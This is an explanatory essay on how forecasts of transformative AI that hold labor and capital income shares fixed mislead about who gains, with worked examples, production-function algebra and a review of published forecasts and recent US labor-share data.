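# Fixed income shares in forecasts of transformative AI: why they mislead about who gains

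## Income shares and what a fixed-share forecast assumes

A country's national income is what its residents earn from production in a year. Economists divide it between labor and capital, the "factors" of production, and call the two fractions factor shares. The labor share is the fraction paid for work, including wages and benefits. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital, meaning buildings, machines, software and the firms that hold them. A household income share is the fraction of all personal income that one group of households receives, such as the tenth with the highest incomes, whether the money came from a job or from stock in a company.

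Many forecasts of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are fixed-share forecasts, which project total income and then divide it in today's proportions. A forecaster who uses this method and expects AI to double output will conclude that income doubles for workers, owners, and every group of households. A variant extends the past trend of the shares instead of holding them constant. Forecasters who use either method are making assumptions about how production works and who owns the machines, usually without stating them.

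### A simple national income account

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* give these figures for the first quarter of 2026, at annual rates:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Gross value added (all output) | 31,539.4 |
| Less: depreciation (wear on existing capital) | 5,276.0 |
| Net value added | 26,263.4 |
| – Compensation of employees | 16,100.8 |
| – Taxes on production, less subsidies | 2,222.0 |
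| – Net operating surplus | 7,940.6 |

Net value added is within 0.3 percent of national income, which also counts income from abroad. The labor share depends on which total is used. Compensation is 51 percent of gross value added, 61 percent of net value added, and 67 percent of net value added excluding taxes, which are neither pay nor profit.

The operating surplus includes some labor income, because it counts the earnings of people who run their own businesses. A self-employed plumber's earnings, for example, are partly pay for plumbing and partly a return on the van. This proprietors' income came to $2.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026). Counting all of it as labor income raises the labor share of national income from about 62 to 70 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*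 explains that the agency counts only part of it as labor income. It assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector, and treats the remainder as a return on capital. The agency's headline measure covers only nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy, and divides labor compensation by gross output. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

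In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, DiSalvo and York argue that much of the other 47 percent, which commentators often attribute to capital, never reaches owners because it replaces worn-out equipment or goes to the government. After removing depreciation and taxes, they put employee compensation at 68.3 percent of the remainder and capital at 22.6 to 31.7 percent, depending on how they treat proprietors' income. They are right to remove depreciation, but they treat taxes less consistently, subtracting corporate income tax from profits while leaving workers' income tax in compensation. Putting the corporate tax back would lower their labor share by two or three points.

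A forecaster has to apply an income share to the total it was calculated from. Multiplying the 67 percent share by gross output for early 2026 gives $21.1 trillion of employee compensation, when the true figure was $16.1 trillion. The forecast would be off by $5 trillion before accounting for any effect of AI.

### The forecast in two steps

With a consistent share in hand, the fixed-share forecast runs as follows.

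1. Labor income = today's labor share × forecast output. Capital income is the rest.
2. Each group of households receives its present fraction of labor income and its present fraction of capital income.

Some forecasters skip the first step and apply a household income share directly to the new total. The result is the same as long as the shares in both steps stay constant.

An invented country has an output of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent. The top tenth of households earns a quarter of all pay and owns four fifths of the capital. The other nine tenths therefore receive 45 from work and 8 from capital, 53 in all, and the top tenth receives 47. AI then doubles output. The table compares the fixed-share forecast with two other outcomes in which output also doubles but the labor share changes.

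| Case | Labor income | Capital income | Lower nine tenths | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, output 100, labor share 60% | 60 | 40 | 53 | 47 |
| Output 200, labor share still 60% | 120 | 80 | 106 | 94 |
| Output 200, labor share 40% | 80 | 120 | 84 | 116 |
| Output 200, labor share 70% | 140 | 60 | 117 | 83 |

Even if the output forecast is perfect, the fixed-share forecast overstates the income of the bottom 90 percent by about a quarter if the labor share falls to 40 percent, and understates it by about a tenth if the labor share rises to 70 percent.

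The size of the error follows from a short formula. Write *s* for the labor share, *p* for a group's fraction of all pay, and *q* for its fraction of all capital income. The group's household income share is then

*ps* + *q*(1 − *s*)

so each point that the labor share loses costs the group (*p* − *q*) points. For the lower nine tenths *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.20, and a fall of 20 points in the labor share takes 11 points from their share of income, from 53 to 42 percent.

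### The elasticity of substitution

How far factor shares can move depends on how readily firms swap one factor for the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For total capital and total labor, it is called the capital-labor elasticity, written σ_KL. If capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more capital per worker, σ_KL is 0.5.

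Inputs are gross complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey for non-economists, Trammell and Korinek (2020) give left and right shoes as the limiting case of complements. The elasticity between them is zero, so people buy them in the same ratio whatever their prices. Their example of close substitutes is factory-made and handmade goods.

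The same elasticity also determines how prices respond to quantities. If capital per worker grows by 1 percent, the relative price of capital must fall by 1/σ_KL percent before firms will employ all of it. Income shares stay fixed as capital accumulates only if the elasticity is exactly 1, because the lower price then fully offsets the larger quantity.

Automation also involves the task elasticity, σ_T, which measures substitution between tasks in production, such as drafting a contract and delivering a parcel. It may differ widely from σ_KL. Economy-wide elasticities can also differ sharply from those inside firms. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Hendrik Houthakker showing that an economy can have an elasticity of 1 even when each of its firms combines capital and labor in rigid proportions, with an elasticity of zero. An estimate of σ_KL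 is therefore little help in judging how easily AI replaces people in a particular firm or sector.

### Why Cobb-Douglas holds the labor share constant

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Growth economists often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ_KL − 1)/σ_KL

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. A and B stand for technology. A rise in A makes each machine count for more (capital-augmenting progress), and a rise in B does the same for each worker (labor-augmenting progress). If every factor earns what its last unit adds to output, the labor share is (1 − a)(BL/Y)^ρ, which depends on technology and capital unless ρ is zero.

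When σ_KL equals 1, ρ is zero and the CES formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a single term Z can carry all of the technology. The labor share then takes three lines:

Y = Z K^α L^(1−α)

w = ∂Y/∂L = (1 − α) Z K^α L^(−α) = (1 − α) Y/L

wL/Y = 1 − α

The second line sets the wage, w, equal to the output that one more worker adds. Competition justifies this, since a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. Z, K and L have all dropped out of the third line. Suppose α is 0.4 and the capital stock grows tenfold. Output rises to about 2.5 times its old level. Each machine now earns about a quarter of what it did before, so ten times as many machines bring in about 2.5 times the old capital income. Wages also rise to about 2.5 times their old level, so the split between labor and capital remains 60 to 40.

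The model's exponents fix these shares from the start. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, Cobb-Douglas rules out by construction that technology could benefit capital at labor's expense, and economists turned to the CES form when they needed to explain falling labor shares. The shares also stay constant only if α does. If AI takes over work that people used to do, a rise in α may describe the change better than a rise in Z, and a forecaster who varies only Z has assumed that income shares won't change. The result also depends on competitive markets, because where firms can charge more than their costs, the labor share falls as their markups grow, even if α is unchanged.

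### The other ground for a constant share

There is a theoretical basis for assuming constant factor shares under two conditions. The first is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1. The second, which the economist Hirofumi Uzawa analyzed in 1961, is balanced growth with purely labor-augmenting technical progress, which keeps shares constant at any elasticity.

Suppose B grows by 2 percent a year, A and the number of workers stay constant, and people save a constant fraction of their income. Effective labor, BL, doubles in about 35 years, and with enough saving the capital stock doubles too. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The ratio of capital to effective labor is unchanged, and so is the labor share, which depends only on that ratio. The wage doubles, and each unit of capital earns the same as before. Growth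 theorists use this case to explain the long stability of the labor share in industrial countries.

The condition is a demanding one. Capital has to keep pace with effective labor and never outrun it, and technology must go on improving workers rather than machines. (At an elasticity other than 1, steady progress in A would be enough to shift the shares.)

Transformative AI loosely means AI that changes growth and incomes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. For growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it more narrowly as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Balanced growth of Uzawa's kind depends on labor limiting the value of additional capital, because more machines are worth little without more workers, or more productive ones, to run them. Once machines can run without workers,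 that limit disappears, and forecasters can no longer use balanced growth to justify holding income shares fixed.

Rapid growth and a constant labor share can still coexist in one theoretical case. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines unaided, while consumer goods still need both machines and people, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function. If the capital stock grows by 20 percent a year and the capital exponent α is 0.4, consumption grows by 8 percent a year, and workers continue to receive 60 percent of the income from consumer goods. The two economists set the case aside because it depends so heavily on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. That seems right, since a forecaster relying on it would need evidence that consumer industries have exactly that elasticity and will keep it while AI changes how they work.

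### The labor share, the wage and household inequality

People often run these three quantities together, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the others.

The labor share is a fraction and the wage is an amount. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, a primer on an economics blog, writes the share as wages times the quantity of labor, divided by the value of output. Rearranged, this gives

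wage = labor share × output per worker

If the labor share halves while output per worker triples, the wage rises by 50 percent. One of Trammell and Korinek's limiting cases is a future where wages are very high in absolute terms but close to zero as a percentage of output. In their later paper, they treat a steep fall in the labor share as a robust consequence of fully automated production but leave open whether wages rise or fall. So a collapsing labor share does not by itself imply that workers will be poor, and their pay may not rise under a constant share if output stalls.

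Differences in prices can also make workers' real pay grow more slowly than productivity. Workers spend their pay on consumer goods, while output also includes machines and buildings, whose prices may rise more slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the difference between the consumer and output price indexes accounted for virtually all of the gap that opened between American productivity and real hourly pay from the early 1970s to about 2000. A fixed-share forecast that uses a single price index to convert output into living standards would miss such a gap.

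Household inequality depends on who receives the pay and who owns the capital. The labor share measures neither, because a chief executive's pay and a cleaner's pay both count as labor income. In the invented country, suppose output is 200 and the labor share is still 60 percent, but the lower nine tenths' part of all pay drops from 75 to 60 percent. Their income is then 88 instead of the 106 in the fixed-share forecast, which is almost as bad for them as a labor share of 40 percent. Conversely, if every group owned capital in the same proportion as it earned wages, *p* would equal *q*, and the labor share could fall to zero without changing any group's share of income.

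National income and personal income are also different totals. Federal Reserve figures show that in the third quarter of 2025, American corporations kept $1.3 trillion of their $3.6 trillion in after-tax profits rather than paying it out as dividends. That money makes shareholders richer as their stock gains value, but it counts only toward national income, not toward anyone's personal income that year. Government benefits count toward personal income but not national income. A forecaster who multiplies national income by the top tenth's share of personal income mixes the two totals, and the mismatch grows if AI firms earn large profits and reinvest them.

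## Where published forecasts hold shares fixed

Few published forecasts of AI's effects explicitly multiply future output by today's labor share. More often the forecaster fixes something else, such as a task's weight in the economy or each household's share of all profits, and stops before dividing the gain. People who use the forecast then divide the gain themselves, usually in today's proportions. Finding the fixed share requires going through each method step by step.

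### Cost savings weighted by task

The best-known cautious forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital. The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in single activities add up across an economy:

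productivity gain = fraction of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If an activity accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, 0.5 percent of the economy's resources become available for other uses. This calculation doesn't require an elasticity of substitution, because firms have already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks, and changing the mix after a small fall in one price saves them almost nothing more.

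Acemoglu estimates that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20 percent of labor income, and he expects firms to find AI worth using in 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of the economy. An average cost saving of about 15 percent in these tasks would raise productivity by roughly 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 4.6 percent is held fixed, because it is the weight of the affected tasks in today's economy. Whether holding it fixed matters depends on the size of the change. The table compares a change of Acemoglu's size with a hypothetical one in which AI cuts costs by 90 percent in half of the economy. The last three columns give exact results from a CES function over tasks, for three values of the task elasticity σ_T.

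| | Hulten formula | σ_T = 0.5 | σ_T = 1 | σ_T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% saving on 4.6% of the economy: output gain | 0.69% | 0.72% | 0.75% | 0.81% |
| New weight of those tasks | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 90% saving on 50% of the economy: output gain | 45% | 131% | 216% | 450% |
| New weight of those tasks | 50% | 24% | 50% | 91% |

The formula is close for the small change whatever the elasticity, so a forecaster can hold task weights fixed for a modest technology. That assumption is not safe for transformative AI, because the formula fails badly for the large change, where the weight of the affected tasks ends up anywhere from a quarter of the economy to nearly all of it.

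Acemoglu fixes the weight of a task but lets the labor share change. In the model behind the estimate, capital can take over tasks from workers, which lowers the labor share, and Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labor income. Assigning workers 60 percent of the 0.7 percent gain because they receive 60 percent of income today therefore contradicts his paper.

### The Penn Wharton estimate

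The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the same method with larger inputs in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025). The calculation has five steps.

1. Tasks exposed to generative AI account for 40 percent of labor income. Acemoglu's figure is half as large, mainly because it leaves out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent.
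2. The exposed fraction of GDP equals the exposed fraction of labor income.
3. Firms will eventually automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. That makes just under 10 percent of GDP, rising to about 15 percent over two decades.
4. AI saves 25 percent of labor costs on those tasks, rising to 40 percent. Multiplying by labor's share of the income from exposed tasks turns this into a saving on total cost.
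5. An adoption curve, drawn from the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, sets how much of the gain has arrived by each date.

In the resulting forecast, productivity is 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

Labor income enters at steps 2 and 4. Suppose that exposed tasks account for 40 percent of labor income and that labor income is 60 percent of GDP. Exposed labor income is then 24 percent of GDP. Office work needs relatively little machinery, so the labor share within exposed tasks might be 80 percent, in which case those tasks would produce 30 percent of GDP, not the 40 percent used at step 2. This error is harmless if the forecaster uses the economy-wide labor share at step 4, because 0.40 × 0.60 and 0.30 × 0.80 both equal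 24 percent. Multiplying the 40 percent by 80 percent instead would overstate the gain by a third.

Arnon's calculation needs a labor share for the whole economy, but Arnon gives no path for it. Exposure, cost savings and adoption all rise over the decades. A constant labor share of 60 percent roughly reproduces the long-run result, since 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 is 3.6 percent and the published figure is 3.7. If the labor share had fallen to 40 percent by then, the same percentage saving on labor costs would add a third less to output. Holding the labor share fixed can therefore distort the output forecast as well as the division of the gain.

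Arnon also reports the same percentage gain for GDP as for productivity, which implies no extra investment. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a capital exponent of 0.4, a 3.7 percent rise in productivity would make capital more profitable. If investment continued until the return on capital fell back to its old level, output would rise about 6 percent.

The Penn Wharton estimate does not divide the gain between workers and owners, and its definitions would make that division hard to work out. Arnon counts a task as automated whether AI replaces the worker or makes the worker faster. The distinction doesn't matter for calculating cost savings, but the two can have opposite effects on the labor share. Arnon also lists new products and new tasks for people among the projection's omissions, and the creation of new tasks is one of the main ways labor regains income after automation. The estimate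 is therefore an output forecast that includes a labor share, and it becomes a fixed-share forecast only when someone uses it to project wages or household incomes in today's proportions.

### Budget projections

Budget forecasters have to decide what kind of income extra output will be, because governments tax wages and profits differently. In very preliminary work, Arnon estimates that AI will reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over 2026–2035. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, projects that federal debt will be about $435 billion lower by 2035 and real GDP about 1.9 percent higher.

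Suppose, hypothetically, that the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and that AI adds 100 to national income. If workers receive 60 of it and capital owners receive the rest, the government collects 26. If workers receive only 20, it collects 22, which is 15 percent less from the same GDP. Social Security is more vulnerable because most of its revenue comes from a payroll tax on earnings. In this example, the payroll tax revenue it gains from AI would be two thirds smaller.

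A Brookings Institution working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, models an AI shock over ten years in four scenarios. Of the channels it considers, which include GDP, interest rates, mortality, labor force participation and defense spending, GDP growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits. That ranking is plausible, but how much a given amount of growth changes the deficit depends on how much revenue each dollar of GDP brings in, which varies with factor shares.

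The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, expects AI to raise productivity modestly, according to Third Way. That expectation is compatible with a constant or a changing labor share. Even using a Cobb-Douglas production function would not show that an agency holds the share fixed, because the agency can use one to project potential output and still forecast wages and profits separately from recent data. CBO and the Social Security trustees would be making fixed-share forecasts if they held the ratio of compensation to GDP constant, or if they set growth in real hourly compensation equal to growth in productivity, with the same price index for both. Readers can find either rule in an agency's method for projecting incomes, but not in its GDP forecast.

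### Simulations that scale up today's incomes

Governments and research institutes use tax-benefit simulations to work out who gains and loses from a change in policy. The modeler starts with a sample of households from a survey or tax returns and calculates each one's taxes and benefits. To simulate a future year, the modeler first multiplies the recorded incomes by growth factors, which is called uprating. The choice of factors determines which income shares stay fixed.

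A modeler who multiplies every income by the same factor holds all income shares fixed. In the previous section's invented country, the bottom 90 percent of households start with 45 from work and 8 from capital. Doubling both produces a forecast of 106 for these households, even if the labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent.

A more careful modeler multiplies wages by 1.33 and capital income by 3. The lower nine tenths then receive 60 from work and 24 from capital, or 84 in all, which is correct if everyone's share of total capital has stayed the same. Separate factors let the labor share change, but they still fix each household's share of all pay and of all capital income. If the richest tenth had bought most of the new data centers and robots, so that the lower nine tenths' share of capital income fell from 20 to 10 percent, the lower group would receive 72 in all.

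Wages raise a similar problem. If a simulation uprates all pay by a single factor, a translator and a plumber get the same percentage raise, even if AI does most translation and no plumbing. Modelers can use separate factors for occupations, but then they need a forecast for each one. Readers need to know a simulation's uprating rules before they can fairly call it "fixed-share".

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

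Forecasters can also ask experts instead of building a model. The most detailed survey of this kind is by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

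Respondents gave unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they expect, and then forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists on average gave the scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They may be coming to see the rapid scenario as more likely. The median economist in the survey gave it 10 percent, while the median in a separate expert panel, polled in February and March 2026, gave it 20 percent.

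The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Latest figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, as part of all wealth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

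The unconditional growth forecasts are very close to recent growth rates, but higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025–2029, eight of which lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. AI experts were only slightly more optimistic, forecasting 3.0 percent growth for 2050. Economists explained the small effect mainly by noting that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to spread. They also cited an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

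The wealth forecasts also continue a trend. The richest tenth held 62.7 percent of wealth in 1985, the lowest point in recent decades, and 71.2 percent in 2023. A straight line through those two points would reach about 77 percent in 2050, somewhat above the 75 percent the economists forecast unconditionally. Under rapid progress they expect 80 percent, a level the country last reached in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. These figures do not give the richest tenth's share of household income, which also depends on pay and on the return their assets earn.

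Karger and colleagues asked about the labor share as a secondary measure of inequality, and respondents expected it to fall, so the survey is not a fixed-share forecast. The median economist expects a fall of more than five percentage points by 2050, even without assuming rapid progress. The median AI expert expects the labor share to drop to 40 percent in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the growth forecasts imply a GDP of $43.7 trillion in 2050, or $54.7 trillion under rapid progress. Multiplying by the forecast labor shares gives labor income of about $21.9 trillion and $24.6 trillion. Rapid progress adds $11 trillion to output but less than $3 trillion to labor income, so workers receive a quarter of the extra output. With a fixed labor share, they would receive 55 percent of it.

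Median household income diverges even further from output. Economists expect it to be 16 percent higher in 2050 than in 2023, while growth of 2.5 percent a year would make GDP 85 percent larger over the 25 years from 2025. Population growth can explain only part of that gap. These comparisons combine median answers to separate questions, so no single respondent necessarily holds all of these views. They still suggest that many economists who forecast ordinary growth do not expect households to share in it equally.

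Users of the survey can easily lose this information. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes how a team at Yale drew on a survey of economists and technologists for a budget projection. The team fed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade, into a small macroeconomic model. The deficit shrinks if workers move smoothly into new jobs and full employment continues. A forecaster who takes only a growth rate from Karger and colleagues' survey and applies today's labor share replaces the respondents' view of distribution with a different one.

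### The case for holding shares fixed

Holding the share fixed requires only one number, which statistical agencies publish regularly. To let it vary, a forecaster needs at least an elasticity of substitution, a path for the capital stock, and a judgment about which tasks AI will take over and which new ones will appear. A mistake in any of these could easily distort the forecast more than a fixed share would.

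Holding the labor share fixed usually causes only a small error over short horizons, because the share has tended to move slowly. If the economists in the survey are right about 2030, a fixed share would overstate labor income that year by about 2 percent. Their uncertainty about growth matters far more. The median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for average growth up to 2030 are 1 and 4 percent a year, and after five years output would be 16 percent higher at the faster rate. Over such horizons, a forecaster with limited time would do better to work on the growth rate than on the labor share.

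The argument for holding shares fixed weakens as the horizon lengthens. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point to declining labor shares across advanced economies since the 1980s, so the small annual errors from assuming a fixed share can accumulate in one direction. On the economists' own forecasts, a fixed share would overstate labor income in 2050 by 11 percent, or by 23 percent under rapid progress.

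Defenders of the practice can also say that economists have no agreed model to replace it. The labor share falls in the full-automation models that Trammell and Korinek review, but in other models partial automation leaves it steady or even raises it. In the survey, Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about the economy's future path came more from differences over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how fast AI would improve.

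However, disagreement about the size of a change is a weak reason to forecast no change. A constant share would be a sensible compromise if expert opinion were spread evenly around today's figure, but in this survey it is not. Even in the slow scenario, where AI remains an assistant, the median economist forecasts a labor share of 52 percent in 2050, more than three percentage points below its present level.

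## Why the labor share stayed stable, and how it is moving now

For most of the twentieth century, the evidence supported forecasters who held the labor share fixed. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities in the growth of industrial countries, which economists now call the Kaldor facts. Output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to labor and capital stay roughly constant.

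These facts are linked, because the capital share equals the return on capital times the ratio of capital to output. If a country's capital is worth four years of output and earns 10 percent a year before depreciation, its owners receive 40 percent of output. A Cobb-Douglas function has a stable share built in, so it cannot explain why the share is stable. One of economists' two main explanations is that inventors keep improving whichever factor has become scarce. The other is that automation raises the capital share while better machines lower it by about as much.

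### Invention aimed at scarce labor

In Uzawa's balanced growth, income shares stay constant if technical progress is purely labor-augmenting, but this does not explain why progress should take that form. *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2003) gives a reason based on profit. Firms can pay for research that makes either workers or machines more effective. An invention that makes every worker 1 percent more effective is worth about 1 percent of the wage bill, so firms have more reason to look for one when wages are a larger share of income.

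Suppose output is 100, total wages are 60, and σ_KL is 0.5. Capital grows by 20 percent while effective labor stays constant. At this elasticity, the ratio of labor income to capital income also rises by 20 percent, from 1.5 to 1.8, and the labor share rises from 60 to 64 percent. Labor-augmenting inventions are now more valuable relative to capital-augmenting ones, so firms produce more of them. Once those inventions have raised effective labor by 20 percent, the labor share returns to 60 percent.

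This correction works only if σ_KL is below 1. If it is above 1, labor-augmenting inventions raise the labor share, which makes more inventions of the same kind profitable. The share then drifts away from its old level.

Some international evidence fits the account. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends*, find that labor became more efficient and capital less efficient in the great majority of 29 rich countries. This is only moderate support, because economists can't observe efficiency directly and have to infer it from output, inputs and incomes by assuming a production function.

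Firms facing expensive labor can also replace workers instead of making them more effective. The labor share falls in that case too, but Acemoglu's 2003 model doesn't include automation and gives no reason for the fall to stop at the old level.

### Automation offset by better machines

Most inventions do not look labor-augmenting. Computers, aircraft and robots are all new or better capital. Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, show how an economy in which progress takes this form can still have a constant labor share. In a simplified version of their formula, in which machines are equally productive in every automated task,

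capital share = β / Q, where Q = (z/R)^(1 − σ_T)

Here β is the fraction of tasks that firms have automated, z is what a machine produces in one of those tasks, and R is the machine's rental price. Q, an index of capital productivity, rises when machines improve, provided that the task elasticity σ_T is below 1.

The formula follows from how firms divide their spending among tasks. In a CES economy, a task's share of total cost equals the ratio of its unit cost to the cost of final output, raised to the power 1 − σ_T. An automated task costs R/z per unit, and summing the shares of all automated tasks gives β/Q. Better machines lower the capital share because they make automated tasks cheaper, and firms that need all tasks together don't buy enough more of the automated ones to offset the lower price.

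The table gives hypothetical cases with σ_T at 0.5 and a constant rental price of capital.

| Case | Tasks automated (β) | Machine output per dollar of rent (z/R) | Index Q | Labor share | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.0 |
| More automation and better machines | 80% | 4.00 | 2.0 | 60% | 4.0 |
| More automation only | 80% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 47% | 2.4 |
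| Better machines only | 60% | 4.00 | 2.0 | 70% | 1.4 |

When β and Q both rise by a third, the labor share ends where it began, even though firms have automated half of the tasks that people did before. If automation outpaces improvements in machines, the labor share falls by 13 points. If machines improve without taking on new tasks, it rises by 10 points. Wages rise in every case, and workers gain more in the case where their share falls than in the case where it rises.

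The formula doesn't require β and Q to rise together, and it limits how long they can, since β cannot exceed 100 percent. A capital share of 40 percent is therefore impossible once Q passes 2.5. From then on, a stable share requires machine productivity to level off relative to the rental price while firms keep automating a shrinking remainder of human work.

Other mechanisms produce the same result. The economists Struck and Velic explain labor's large share by the quality of goods. In their model, high-quality capital stays scarce as the economy grows, although capital measured in units of some past year's quality becomes abundant. In aggregate, the model still behaves like one with labor-augmenting progress. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from a long stretch of constant shares which mechanism produced them, and the mechanisms may respond differently to AI.

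### The American record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share series for nonfarm business begins in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). In 2026 it fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter to 52.8 in the second and 52.7 in the third. The third-quarter figure is the lowest in the series (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

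The difference of a tenth of a point between the last two quarters means little. The Bureau has since revised second-quarter growth in hourly compensation down by one percentage point at an annual rate, which alone lowers the labor share by about 0.13 points. Revisions of that size are far too small to explain the longer fall.

A broader measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Corporate profits reached a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

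When the labor share began to decline depends on the measure. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the decline to 2001, after half a century between 60 and 65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Those figures can't come from the nonfarm business series, which never exceeded 66.2 percent. The paper's own estimates use another dataset, in which the share falls by only about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019, or roughly four points in all.

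If the survey by Karger and colleagues used the nonfarm business measure, as its starting figure of 55.5 percent suggests, the labor share has already fallen below the 54.3 percent that the median economist expected for 2030.

### How measurement changes the trend

Barr accepts that changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain part of the fall, but says a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

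Self-employment is one source of the problem. The Bureau credits proprietors with the same hourly pay as employees, so the share of their income counted as labor's changes whenever their earnings and employees' pay grow at different rates. Suppose proprietors earn 100, of which the Bureau counts 90 as pay for their hours. If their earnings rise to 150 and the imputed pay rises only to 100, labor's share of their income drops from 90 to 67 percent, even if the extra money comes from their own skill. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall in the headline measure up to that time to this procedure.

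Higher depreciation can lower the gross labor share even if the net share is constant. In early 2026, depreciation was 17 percent of American gross value added, and employees received 61 percent of the rest. If depreciation had been 13 percent and the net share the same, compensation would have been 53 percent of gross value added instead of 51. The chips in data centers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the AI boom will probably lower the gross share more than the net share.

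Housing matters because statisticians count the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves as income, and almost no one works to produce it. If labor receives 60 percent of all income outside housing, and housing grows from 5 to 10 percent of total income, the overall labor share falls from 57 to 54 percent even if employers change nothing. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) found that housing accounted for essentially all of the long-run rise in the American net capital share since 1948. The nonfarm business series leaves out homeowners' implicit rent, so that rent cannot explain the record low in the series.

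### Competing explanations for the fall

The explanation closest to the Jones and Liu formula is that automation has outpaced whatever used to offset it. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used changes in labor shares within American industries to estimate how much automation reduced the demand for labor and how much new tasks for people increased it. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks added 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss rose to 0.70 percent a year and the gain fell to 0.35 percent. The timing fits well, but the method infers automation from the labor shares themselves, so anything else that lowers an industry's labor share would look like automation.

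The international data are hard to reconcile with a purely technological explanation. Autor and Kausik find that the labor share rose slightly in eleven other industrial countries between 1995 and 2021, by an average of 0.06 percent a year, even though firms in Germany and Japan could buy much the same machines as American ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that labor shares have declined across advanced economies since the 1980s. The two findings are compatible if much of the fall abroad came before 1995.

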